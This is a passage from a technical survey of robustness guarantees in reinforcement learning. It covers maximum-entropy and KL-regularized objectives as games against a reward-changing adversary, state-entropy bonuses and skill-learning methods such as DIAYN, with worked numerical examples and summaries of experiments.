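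The value compared with ε also depends on the units used to measure the action. For a range of length 20, an unchanged reward has a value of ln 20 = 3.0. In units 40 times larger, the range has length 0.5 and the value becomes ln 0.5 = −0.69. The original reward is then inside the set at ε = 0, although the problem has not changed.

### Measuring against a reference policy

Brekelmans and colleagues remove these oddities by replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty, the KL divergence from a reference policy π₀. At temperature 1, the objective in each state becomes the expected reward minus KL(π ‖ π₀), and the adversary's constraint becomes

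Σₐ π₀(a | s) exp( r(s, a) − r̃(s, a) ) ≤ 1.

The original reward now satisfies the constraint exactly, because every exponential is 1 and the reference probabilities sum to 1. The worst reduction is ln(π/π₀), so the adversary lowers the reward for actions that the policy takes more often than the reference does and raises it for actions it takes less often.

In the bandit, the KL divergence from a uniform reference equals ln 2 minus the policy's entropy. The best policy is still (0.731, 0.269), but the objective falls by 0.693 to 1.620. The worst reward makes both arms worth 1.620, lowering the first arm's reward by 0.380 and raising the second's by 0.620. Under the original reward the policy earns 1.731, now above the guarantee, as it should be.

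If there are |A| actions, the constraint with a uniform reference is the same as the original constraint with a budget of ln |A| in each state. Changing the reference therefore moves the boundary of the robust set without changing the policy.

A different reference changes the policy. If the reference chooses the first arm with probability 0.9, the trained policy chooses it with probability 0.961, and the worst reward makes both arms worth 1.935. The first arm loses only 0.065, compared with 0.380 under the uniform reference. When a reference strongly favors one action, a policy that stays close to it is thus protected only against small cuts to that action's reward. This matters when the reference is an existing model, as in the language-model experiments.

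### Whether more randomness helps

The two versions also lead to opposite conclusions about temperature. With the entropy bonus and no budget, the adversary must satisfy Σₐ exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1. Every Δ in this set is negative, so a higher temperature brings each exponential closer to 1 and makes the constraint harder to meet. In the bandit, an adversary who raises both arms' rewards equally must add at least 0.693 to each at temperature 1 and 1.386 at temperature 2. The robust set therefore shrinks as the temperature rises, which Eysenbach and Levine describe in an appendix as a somewhat surprising loss of robustness.

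With a reference policy, the set instead grows as the temperature rises. At a very low temperature, the adversary can only raise rewards or leave them unchanged. At a very high temperature, the average reduction in reward, weighted by the reference policy, must approximately not exceed zero. The adversary can then cut one arm's reward deeply if it raises the other's by about as much.

An altered reward of (1.6, 2) lowers the first arm's reward by 0.4 and raises the second's by 1. For a uniform reference, the table compares the best policy's guarantee with its return under this altered reward.

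| Temperature | Probability of the first arm | Guaranteed return with the entropy bonus | Guaranteed return with the reference | Return under (1.6, 2) | Is (1.6, 2) in the reference version's set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 2.063 | 1.717 | 1.648 | No |
| 1 | 0.731 | 2.313 | 1.620 | 1.708 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.622 | 2.948 | 1.562 | 1.751 | Yes |

At a temperature of 0.5, the altered reward is outside the set, and the policy earns less than the guaranteed return. The altered reward enters the set at a temperature of about 0.71.

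Brekelmans and colleagues argue that the surprising result comes from using entropy instead of a divergence, and that stronger regularization does make a policy more robust. They are right about the set of rewards the guarantee covers. With entropy, the set shrinks because the budget stays at zero while the amount needed to include the unchanged reward, α ln |A|, rises with the temperature. Their version raises the budget at the same rate and is closer to what a designer wants, a guarantee that includes the specified reward and allows for some rewards turning out lower.

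But a larger set does not mean a better outcome for every reward. As the temperature rises, the guaranteed return with the reference falls from 1.717 to 1.562, and the return under the original reward falls from 1.881 to 1.622. A low temperature is therefore better when the designer expects only small errors in the reward.

The 2021 paper also supports high temperatures in places. Its main text stresses that robustness requires a relatively large entropy coefficient, and in its theorem about changed dynamics, the robust set is larger when the policy is more random.

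### Why the worst change is the advantage

In the bandit, the worst reward makes both arms equally good. Ortega and Lee described this indifference for single decisions in 2014, and Brekelmans and colleagues extend it to sequences of decisions. Let V(s) be the best regularized return from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is called the advantage of the action. The best policy is

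π(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α ).

At worst, the adversary reduces the reward by α ln(π/π₀). For the best policy, this equals Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage of each action.

In a two-step example, the agent first chooses between left and right. Right gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Left gives no reward and leads to the two-armed bandit, which has a value of 1.620 with a uniform reference. The value of the first state is ln( ½(e^1.620 + e^1) ) = 1.357, so left has an advantage of 0.263 and right has one of −0.357. The adversary changes the reward for left from 0 to −0.263, the reward for right from 1 to 1.357, and the reward for each arm of the bandit to 1.620. Every route now has a total reward of 1.357.

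This works for any number of steps. With a discount factor γ, subtracting the advantage from the reward leaves

r̃(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state).

When we add these rewards along a path, the value of every state after the first cancels, because the previous step subtracted it. Only the starting state's value remains, so every policy has the same expected return.

The tie appears only when the policy is optimal. If the agent chooses both arms equally often in the bandit, its policy equals the uniform reference and the worst reduction is zero. The worst reward is then still (2, 1), so the agent could do better by choosing the first arm more often. Brekelmans and colleagues use this to test whether a policy is optimal in a gridworld, where the agent earns 5 for collecting a pill and loses 1 for each step in water. Next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving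 towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. At the lowest temperature, the agent behaved almost deterministically and could withstand only a weak adversary.

The worst change also equals the advantage for α-divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence, with a correction for actions to which the policy gives zero probability. (This α is not the temperature.) Under some α-divergences, unlike under KL, the policy can give an action zero probability, and the actions may then no longer be tied.

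### Choosing a training reward for a given set

So far, the training reward has determined the robust set. A designer may instead start with a list of plausible rewards and want one policy that does well under the worst of them. Eysenbach and Levine prove that some training reward always makes MaxEnt RL find such a policy. If that policy is π*, the training reward is ln π*. The MaxEnt objective then equals minus the KL divergence from π to π*, so it is largest when π = π*. But the designer must already know π* to write down this reward.

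They also propose a method that doesn't require the answer. It searches for a training reward r such that, for each reward r′ on the list, Σₐ exp(r − r′) ≤ 1 in every state. Every r′ is then in the robust set of r at ε = 0, so the MaxEnt objective is a lower bound on the worst return. The method alternates between improving r and finding the best policy for it.

Suppose the list contains the rewards (2, 1) and (1, 2). By symmetry, we can use the same training reward for both arms, and the constraint allows at most 0.687. MaxEnt RL then chooses the arms equally often, and its objective is 0.687 + 0.693 = 1.380. This policy earns 1.5 under either reward, which is the best worst case. The method finds the right policy but underestimates its return because the robust set also contains many rewards that aren't on the list.

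In ten problems with five arms and five random rewards each, the method reached 91% of the best possible worst-case return on average. Training on the lowest reward listed for each arm reached 56%, and choosing arms at random reached 60%.

### Testing the reward guarantee

Eysenbach and Levine first tested the theorem on five-armed bandits with noisy rewards. They compared MaxEnt RL with fictitious play, a standard method for two-player games in which each side repeatedly responds to the other's average past behaviour. Over ten problems, MaxEnt RL converged to the best worst-case return. Fictitious play failed when it was given only the reward of the arm it had chosen, but was competitive when it was given the rewards of all five.

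In their 2021 experiment, Eysenbach and Levine compared soft actor-critic (SAC), a MaxEnt RL algorithm, with fictitious play and SVG-0 on four simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym. SVG-0 trains a stochastic policy without an entropy bonus. Each method ran with five random seeds. SAC and SVG-0 both achieved high returns under the original reward, but only SAC did well under the worst-case reward.

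The experiment used the formula r − ln π for the worst-case reward rather than searching for a damaging one, so the worst-case score is the ordinary return plus the policy's entropy. SAC trains on that sum, with a weight on the entropy, while SVG-0 trains on the return alone. The experiment therefore shows that SAC can optimize its objective in continuous control, but not that its policies withstand the mistakes designers make when they write rewards.

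The evidence on changed dynamics is more direct. The main theorem of the 2021 paper gives a lower bound on the worst return under altered transition probabilities if the agent trains on a pessimistic reward. This reward includes the logarithm of the original reward, which must be positive, and a bonus for unpredictable transitions. In a simulated task, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the most damaging displacement of the hole. When the hole moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the MaxEnt policy still succeeded. It had learned many routes to the hole, while the standard policy always took the same one.

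### Keeping safe actions available

A policy can keep a high return under changed conditions and still enter a dangerous state. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies a different kind of robustness, in which the agent must keep avoiding failure when noise disturbs its actions.

One method adds a constraint to MaxEnt RL that forbids any action after which the agent could no longer avoid failure. If n safe actions remain in a state, the policy's entropy there is at most ln n. In a gridworld with four moves, this limit is ln 4 = 1.386 in the open but ln 3 = 1.099 beside a cliff. Each step along the edge therefore lowers the maximum entropy bonus by 0.288 times the temperature, which gives the agent a reason to keep away. At higher temperatures, the most probable route runs farther from the cliff and takes longer.

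This effect depends on the penalty's reference policy. A KL penalty towards a uniform choice among all four moves gives the agent the same incentive to stay away from the cliff as an entropy bonus does. If the reference is uniform over only the safe moves, the agent can match it without penalty both beside the cliff and in the open, so the incentive disappears. Replacing an entropy bonus with a KL penalty can therefore change the policy.

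An agent that learns by trial and error usually doesn't know in advance which actions are safe. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty for failure brings the maximum-entropy policy as close as desired to the safety-constrained one. The policy always gives unsafe actions some probability, but once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, its most probable action in each state is safe. The penalty has to grow with the temperature, which sets the weight of the entropy bonus, because a strong enough bonus outweighs any fixed penalty.

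Massiani and colleagues tested the trained policies by always taking the most probable action and adding noise absent in training. In one task, the agent balanced a pendulum and earned a reward for leaning it towards 40 degrees, an angle it could not hold. Policies trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright and withstood stronger noise. A hopping robot also became more robust, but it moved more slowly, and under some policies it stood still. They show this resistance to noise by experiment and leave a proof to future work.

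### Changes that make no difference

Many rewards in a robust set rank all policies the same way. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. These additions cancel along a path, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. The worst reward against an optimal policy is a shaping term with Φ = −V.

Liu and colleagues replace each group of rewards that differ only by shaping with one representative. This leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged if the shaping adds nothing to the return from the start of an episode. It also gives the adversary fewer directions to search. In a gridworld where the adversary improved its reward step by step, a substantial part of each step changed only the shaping. Removing that part led to a policy with a higher worst-case return.

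The entropy and KL versions don't require training an adversary. A neural network learns Φ, the method subtracts the shaping from the specified reward, and PPO trains the policy on the result. Across eight tasks, this raised the average return under the original reward by 17.6% with entropy and by 39.0% with KL. The largest gain was on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where the return with KL rose from 1,583 to 3,288.

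They also trained a walking robot, Walker2d, on randomly shifted rewards that could encourage walking backwards, and evaluated it under the original reward. The table gives the results with the entropy bonus.

| Treatment of the training reward | Return (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| No change | −260 ± 16 |
| Random shaping added | −226 ± 37 |
| Shaping removed by least squares | −199 ± 9 |
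| Shaping removed using the log-sum-exp cost | −188 ± 9 |

Restoring the shaping in steps lowered the return each time, which supports the claim that removing it caused the improvement. All four returns are still far below the 2,862 that the unmodified method achieved without the shifts, so none of these policies withstood the change well.

The theory also doesn't predict a better policy. Shaping changes every policy's return by the same constant and doesn't affect entropy, so the best MaxEnt policy stays the same. The gains must come from easier training. In the gridworld, the adversary wasted fewer steps, but the PPO experiments have no separate adversary. There, the modified rewards may make returns easier for PPO to estimate.

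## How the two guarantees are related

Starting from the average of its skills limits an agent's adaptation cost under every reward, while a MaxEnt policy has a guaranteed return under a limited set of rewards. Both results come from a game against an adversary who chooses rewards, and in both games the agent's loss under the adversary's best choice is a KL divergence.

### One formula behind both adversaries

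For any two distributions q and σ,

KL(q ‖ σ) = max over f of [ Σ q f − ln Σ σ exp(f) ],

and the maximum is at f = ln(q/σ), plus any constant. This is the pairing of KL divergence with log-sum-exp that both proofs use.

In the skill theorem, f is the reward, q is the occupancy the adversary targets, and σ is the agent's starting occupancy. In the MaxEnt theorem with a reference policy, f is the cut in reward, q is the agent's policy in one state, and σ is the reference policy. So the adversary sets the reward to the log-ratio in the first game and subtracts the log-ratio from the reward in the second.

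### What differs between the two games

| | Average of the skills | MaxEnt RL |
|---|---|---|
| Reward known in training | None | A nominal reward, which the designer specifies |
| Rewards open to the adversary | Any reward on states | A limited set, defined from the nominal reward |
| Agent's reply to the adversary | Adapts to the new reward | None, because the policy is fixed |
| Guarantee | Adaptation cost of at most I* | Return of at least the regularized objective |
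| What the divergence compares | Shares of time in each state | Action probabilities within each state |

The second and third rows depend on each other. The skill theorem can allow any reward only because the agent adapts after the reward is chosen. An agent that stayed at the centre for every reward would have unlimited regret, as would one that only picks its best skill. A policy that can't adapt needs a limit on which rewards the adversary can choose, and the robust set provides that limit.

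Regret and return also differ in how they change when a constant is added to the reward. Lowering the reward by 1 in every state lowers every return by 1 but leaves the adaptation cost unchanged. A theorem about return therefore has to limit how far the reward can be lowered in this way, but a theorem about regret does not.

### Adaptation is already regularized control

The reward-robustness game is nested inside the skill game. Once the agent in the skill theorem sees the reward r, it picks the reachable occupancy q that maximizes q·r − KL(q ‖ ρ), where ρ is its starting occupancy. This is the regularized problem from the previous section, with occupancies in place of action probabilities and ρ as the reference. Brekelmans and colleagues analyse this kind of penalty for state-action occupancies and find that the worst-case change to the reward is again a log-ratio. We derived the connection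 to skill learning ourselves.

Let an adversary change the reward from r to r − Δ after the agent has adapted, with the restriction

Σₛ ρ(s) exp(Δ(s)) ≤ 1.

The formula at the start of this section says that q·Δ is at most KL(q ‖ ρ) plus the logarithm of this sum. The logarithm is at most zero, so for every occupancy q,

return of q under r − Δ ≥ q·r − KL(q ‖ ρ).

The adversary can reach this bound with Δ = ln(q/ρ), or approach it if ρ visits a state that q never visits. The adapted occupancy maximizes the right-hand side, so it has the best worst-case return of all reachable occupancies.

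The adaptation cost is the best achievable return under r minus that same right-hand side. If the agent starts at the centre, Theorem 4.1 limits this cost to I*. Putting the two together, for every reward r and every permitted change Δ,

return of the adapted occupancy under r − Δ ≥ (best achievable return under r) − I*.

Skill training chooses the reference, and the regularized adaptation supplies the robustness.

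For the reward (0, 0, 3) in the running example, the agent adapts from the centre to C, with a return of 0.6 and a divergence of 0.044. The worst permitted change cuts the reward in state 3 by 0.693 and raises it by 0.118 in the other two states. C then earns 0.556, which is exactly 0.6 − 0.044. The general formula guarantees much less, 0.6 − 0.624, because it has to hold for every reward.

### What the combined guarantee is worth

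The robustness doesn't depend on skill learning, since the derivation works for any ρ. Starting from the centre gives the smallest constant, which is 0.223 in the two-policy example, compared with 0.693 from the highest-entropy start.

Each start has its own set of permitted reward changes, so a smaller constant isn't purely an advantage. The reward in a state can fall by at most −ln ρ(s), so the guarantee covers larger reductions in states where the start spends less time. For the centre of the running example, the limit is 0.80 in states 1 and 2 and 2.30 in state 3.

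Eysenbach and colleagues suggested that the KL term could protect against overfitting, and the derivation also makes this idea precise. If r is the agent's estimate of the reward and r − Δ is the true reward, the KL term equals the largest loss of return that a permitted error Δ can cause.

This protects the agent's return but does not limit its regret under the true reward. Suppose the agent sees (0, 0, 3) and adapts to C, but the true reward is (100, 0, 3). This change is allowed because raising a reward only makes the sum smaller. C earns 40.6, well above its guarantee, but A would have earned 90.3.

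Weighting the KL term by λ changes the restriction to Σ ρ exp(Δ/λ) ≤ 1 and the constant to λI*. A larger λ makes the learner safe against more changes, but its return may end further below the best. Temperature creates the same trade-off in MaxEnt RL with a reference policy.

Practical fine-tuning usually penalizes changes in actions, not in occupancies. Part of the guarantee survives this. Let π be the policy after fine-tuning, q its occupancy, and π₀ the policy that produces ρ. Then

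KL(q ‖ ρ) ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × Σₛ q(s) KL( π(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s) ).

To see why, we can suppose that the agent stops at each step with probability 1 − γ. Someone who watched the whole run has at least as much evidence about the policy as someone who saw only the final state. The left-hand side is the evidence in the final state, and the right-hand side is the evidence in the whole run. In the two rooms, raising the probability of staying from 0.909 to 1 gives 0.598 on the left and 9 × 0.095 = 0.858 on the right. An action penalty with this weight therefore gives a valid, though looser, guarantee against the same state changes. The reverse does not hold, because two policies can visit the same states and act differently in them, so an occupancy penalty on states gives no protection against changes that depend on the action.

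### Rewarding an even spread over states

Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that knows its nominal reward and gets a bonus for the entropy of its state occupancy. Let n be the number of states, α the weight of the bonus and ε the adversary's budget. Write Δ(s) for the cut in reward in state s, averaged over the actions the agent takes there. Their theorem says that if the adversary must satisfy

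α ln( (1/n) Σₛ exp(Δ(s)/α) ) ≤ ε,

then the lowest return it can force on a policy with occupancy q is

q·r − α( ln n − H(q) ) − ε.

The bracketed term ln n − H(q) is the KL divergence from q to the uniform distribution. Setting α = 1 and ε = 0 gives the nested result with a uniform reference.

The skill centre is uniform when the agent can reach every distribution over states. An agent that adapts from the average of its skills then chooses the same occupancy and has the same robust set as an agent that maximizes return plus state entropy.

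In other cases, the centre and the uniform reference differ. In the two-policy example, the centre is (0.8, 0.2) and the uniform reference is (0.5, 0.5). In the running example, no policy can produce the uniform distribution. It still works as a reference for a penalty, but an agent couldn't start there, and the guaranteed return can fall 0.774 below the best achievable one, compared with 0.624 for the centre.

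The proof takes the same approach as the one for MaxEnt RL, and Ashlag and colleagues use it to compare three kinds of entropy bonus. In the table, m is the number of actions.

| Bonus for the entropy of | Lowest return | Worst cut in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in each state | return − α(ln m − average action entropy) − ε | α ln(m × probability of the action) + ε |
| States | return − α(ln n − state entropy) − ε | α ln(n × share of the state) + ε |
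| State-action pairs | return − α(ln mn − entropy of the pairs) − ε | α ln(mn × share of the pair) + ε |

The published table omits the factors m, n and mn from the worst cuts, which makes it inconsistent. For example, with two equally likely actions, α = 1 and ε = 0, its worst reward is 0.693 higher than the original for both actions, yet the lowest return in the same row equals the original return. Including the factors, as above, removes the contradiction. In the second row, other cuts lower the return just as much, because only the average over the agent's actions matters.

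### An adversary who sees actions and one who sees routes

The last column lists the information each adversary needs. An adversary facing an action bonus needs only the action probabilities within a state, while one facing a state bonus needs the frequency with which the agent visits each state, which depends on the whole policy and the environment. Ashlag and colleagues call these local and global information.

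The running example separates the two, if we treat it as a single decision with α = 1 and ε = 0.

| Policy | Loss to an adversary who changes action rewards | Loss to an adversary who changes state rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Always C | 1.099 | 0.044 |
| A or B on a coin toss | 0.405 | 0.150 |
| A, B or C with equal probability | 0 | 0.105 |

C always takes the same action, so the first adversary can cut that action's reward by ln 3 if it raises the other actions' rewards enough. But C's landings are spread almost evenly, so the second adversary has little to exploit.

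### Weak and strong regularization

As with the temperature in MaxEnt RL with a reference policy, a larger α allows more changes to the reward. When α is close to zero, no state's reward can fall by more than ε. When α is very large, only the average reduction over all states has to stay below ε.

Ashlag and colleagues plot the sets for two states and ε = 0.5. The largest cut in state 1 then depends on α and on what happens in state 2.

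| Weight α | State 2 unchanged | Reward in state 2 raised by 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| Very large | 1.00 | 10.00 |

They describe the two extremes as similar to limits on the largest change in reward and on the total change. The second comparison is loose, because reward increases would count toward a limit on total change, whereas here they help the adversary.

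### Why changed dynamics are different

Designers also worry about changes to the environment itself, such as a blocked corridor. Ashlag and colleagues prove that no entropy bonus can match this problem exactly. Suppose a bonus or penalty depends on the policy and the original dynamics but not on the reward, and adding it to the return always gives the worst return over some set of changed dynamics. If the reward is the same constant c in every state, every policy earns c under every dynamics, so the bonus must be zero for every policy and every environment.

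The argument applies beyond entropy. The KL penalty in the nested result doesn't depend on the reward either, so the exact guarantee for rewards has no exact counterpart for dynamics. The argument doesn't cover a changed reward because the adversary can alter the constant.

Ashlag and colleagues do prove a lower bound for positive rewards, which depends on the average logarithm of the reward and on the state entropy. Their method gives a weaker bound for the same set of dynamics if the agent also gets an action bonus. They don't claim that either bound is tight, and they note that action entropy often helped in their experiments.

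Ashlag and colleagues also show that entropy can be harmful when bad luck matters more than the average. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 11 with probability 0.9 and −89.01 otherwise, for an average of 0.999. An agent without an entropy bonus takes the safe action. An agent with a bonus of weight 1 gambles about half the time, because the averages are nearly equal. In the worst 5% of its episodes, it gets about −89 instead of 1. They prove that for any positive weight on the bonus, this loss can be arbitrarily large.

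### Walls, scattered obstacles and moved goals

Their experiments compare three agents: one trained without a bonus, one with an action bonus, and one with a state bonus plus some action bonus to keep training stable. For each agent with a bonus, they chose the strongest bonus that reduced performance in the original environment by less than 5%. They trained 25 copies of each agent and tested every copy for 200 episodes.

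The first environment was an empty grid of 8 by 8 squares with a reward of 1 at the goal in the far corner.

| Change at test time | Result |
|---|---|
| A wall six squares long in a random column | State bonus clearly best |
| Seven obstacles at random squares | Both bonuses help, action bonus slightly ahead |
| Goal moved to a random square | Action bonus helps, state bonus helps more |

In a second task, a robot arm pushed a puck towards a goal, and a trial succeeded if the puck ended within 0.1 of it. Three blocks, each 3 centimetres wide, closed off the usual path. The state bonus again gave substantially more successes. A stronger bonus raised the number further until the benefit levelled off.

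The pattern fits the distinction between local and global information. Random actions let an agent get around a single obstacle, but they keep it near one main route, which a long wall closes. However, the walls and blocks change the dynamics, so these results don't test the exact theorem about rewards.

Moving the goal does change the reward, but the worst-case guarantee is very weak in this case. With 64 squares, some square gets at most 1/64 of the agent's time, so no fixed policy can guarantee more than 1/64 of its time at the goal when the goal is in the worst position. The experiment measures success averaged over random goal positions, which is an easier test.

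A follow-up experiment strengthens the case for state entropy. After training with both bonuses, the researchers continued for 2 million steps with the state bonus alone. The entropy of the actions dropped sharply, but the policy remained about as robust as before.

The state bonus needs more data than the others. An agent can compute its action entropy directly, but it has to estimate state entropy from runs. If the estimate uses only one run, the agent can best raise it by always taking the longest route to the goal. This makes the agent predictable, which is the opposite of the intended effect. With four runs per estimate, the advantage over the action bonus was no longer clear. Performance in the original environment hardly changed, so a designer who tested only there wouldn't notice the problem.

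### Repeated attempts at a hidden goal

An agent facing a moved goal could also try again. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) analyse the case where the goal stays the same from one attempt to the next, and the agent knows how likely each candidate is but never learns which one is correct. In their example, a cookie is in one of two jars, and an agent that always opens the same jar may never find it.

If the agent picks goal i with probability π(i) at each attempt, it needs 1/π(i) attempts on average when i is the right one. With a belief p(i), the expected number is

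Σᵢ p(i)/π(i).

Among policies whose probabilities sum to 1, this is smallest when the derivative's magnitude, p(i)/π(i)², is the same for every i, so the best policy is proportional to the square root of the belief. For a belief of (0.9, 0.1), the policy's probabilities are in the ratio 3 to 1.

| Policy | Expected attempts |
|---|---|
| Always the likelier jar | Infinite |
| Match the belief, (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9/0.9 + 0.1/0.1 = 2 |
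| Both jars equally often | 0.9/0.5 + 0.1/0.5 = 2 |
| Square root, (0.75, 0.25) | 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6 |

Matching the belief always takes as many attempts as there are goals, however lopsided the belief is.

MaxEnt RL finds the square-root policy if the reward for choice i is ½ ln p(i), because it chooses with probability proportional to the exponential of the reward. The same holds for the reward ln p(i) at a temperature of 2. In ten bandit problems with five arms and random beliefs, Eysenbach and Levine found that MaxEnt RL converged to the fewest possible attempts.

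The result needs more care for longer tasks, because the paper defines success as reproducing one particular trajectory and then applies the result to reaching a final state. These two criteria differ when some goals have more routes than others. Suppose one goal has probability 0.9 and a single route, and the other has probability 0.1, split equally among four routes. MaxEnt RL then heads for the two goals with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. If any route to the correct goal counts as success, this takes 1.75 attempts on average, while the best policy still takes 1.6.

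The agent also can't remember its failures. With memory, it would open the likelier jar first and then the other one, which takes 1.1 attempts on average and needs no randomness. Eysenbach and Levine admit that the no-memory assumption is strong and defend it for settings where a failure gives no information about the true task. In the jar example, however, a failure shows that the other jar is the right one.

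### A third meaning of regret

Eysenbach and Levine call the expected number of attempts the regret, although by their definition the regret is one less, because each failure adds 1 and the final success adds 0. The same policy is best under either count. Theirs is a third meaning of "regret", after ordinary regret and the adaptation cost, which the 2021 skill paper calls regularized regret. In the hidden-goal version, the regret is the number of failures over many episodes, averaged over a belief, and the agent is never shown the reward.

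The three can favour different policies. Suppose the hidden goal is one of the three landing states in the running example. From the centre, (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), the agent needs ten attempts on average to land in state 3. Policy C needs five, and no policy does better for its hardest goal. If the three goals are equally likely, C needs 3.3 attempts on average and the centre 4.8. C is therefore better for an agent that has to keep guessing, but the centre is a better starting point for one that will learn the reward, because its worst adaptation cost is lower, at 0.624 against 0.661.

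### When one objective uses both kinds of information

*Diversity is All You Need*, or DIAYN, combines mutual information with action entropy. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes its objective as

I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S),

where A is the action. The first term makes skills recognizable from the states they visit. The second asks for varied actions in each state, and the third stops the agent from signalling its skill through actions that lead nowhere new. The last two terms add up to H(A | S, Z), the entropy of each skill's own actions, so the objective is mutual information plus a MaxEnt bonus. In practice, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) describes, the bonus comes from soft actor-critic, the algorithm that trains the policies.

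The minimax guarantee doesn't carry over. In the running example, suppose an episode ends as soon as the agent lands. The objective is then I(S; Z) + H(A | Z), which equals

H(A) − [ I(A; Z) − I(S; Z) ].

The landing state can't carry more information about the label than the action does, so the bracket is never negative. The combined objective is at most ln 3, or about 1.099. The agent reaches that maximum by choosing among the three actions at random under every label, which leaves no distinct skills. Skills A and B score 0.624.

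The result depends on the relative weights. If the agent stays where it landed and γ = 0.9, it collects the information reward for nine steps on average but makes the important choice only once. A and B then score 5.6 against 1.1. These scores leave out the entropy of later actions, which is the same for both. With a small enough bonus the skills survive, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that their average is still the centre. In the two-policy example with a single step, the random policy starts from (0.75, 0.25), and its worst adaptation cost is 0.288 instead of 0.223.

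DIAYN inherits a version of the MaxEnt guarantee. If the discriminator is held fixed once training has converged, each skill is a MaxEnt policy whose nominal reward is the discriminator's score, so it keeps a guaranteed score under the altered scores in its robust set. This protects the skill against some errors in the discriminator. The guarantee does not extend to a task the designer specifies later, because training did not use that task's reward.

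*Diversity is All You Need* reports that one of the learned skills often solved a benchmark task anyway. But in a navigation problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, none of the DIAYN policies reached the goal, because so many of the distinguishable states were irrelevant to reaching it.

The nested result holds for any starting point, so it still applies if a DIAYN agent adapts from the average of its skills with a KL penalty on its occupancy. The constant is then the largest divergence from that average to any reachable occupancy. It is at least I*, and it is infinite if there is a reachable state that none of the skills visits.
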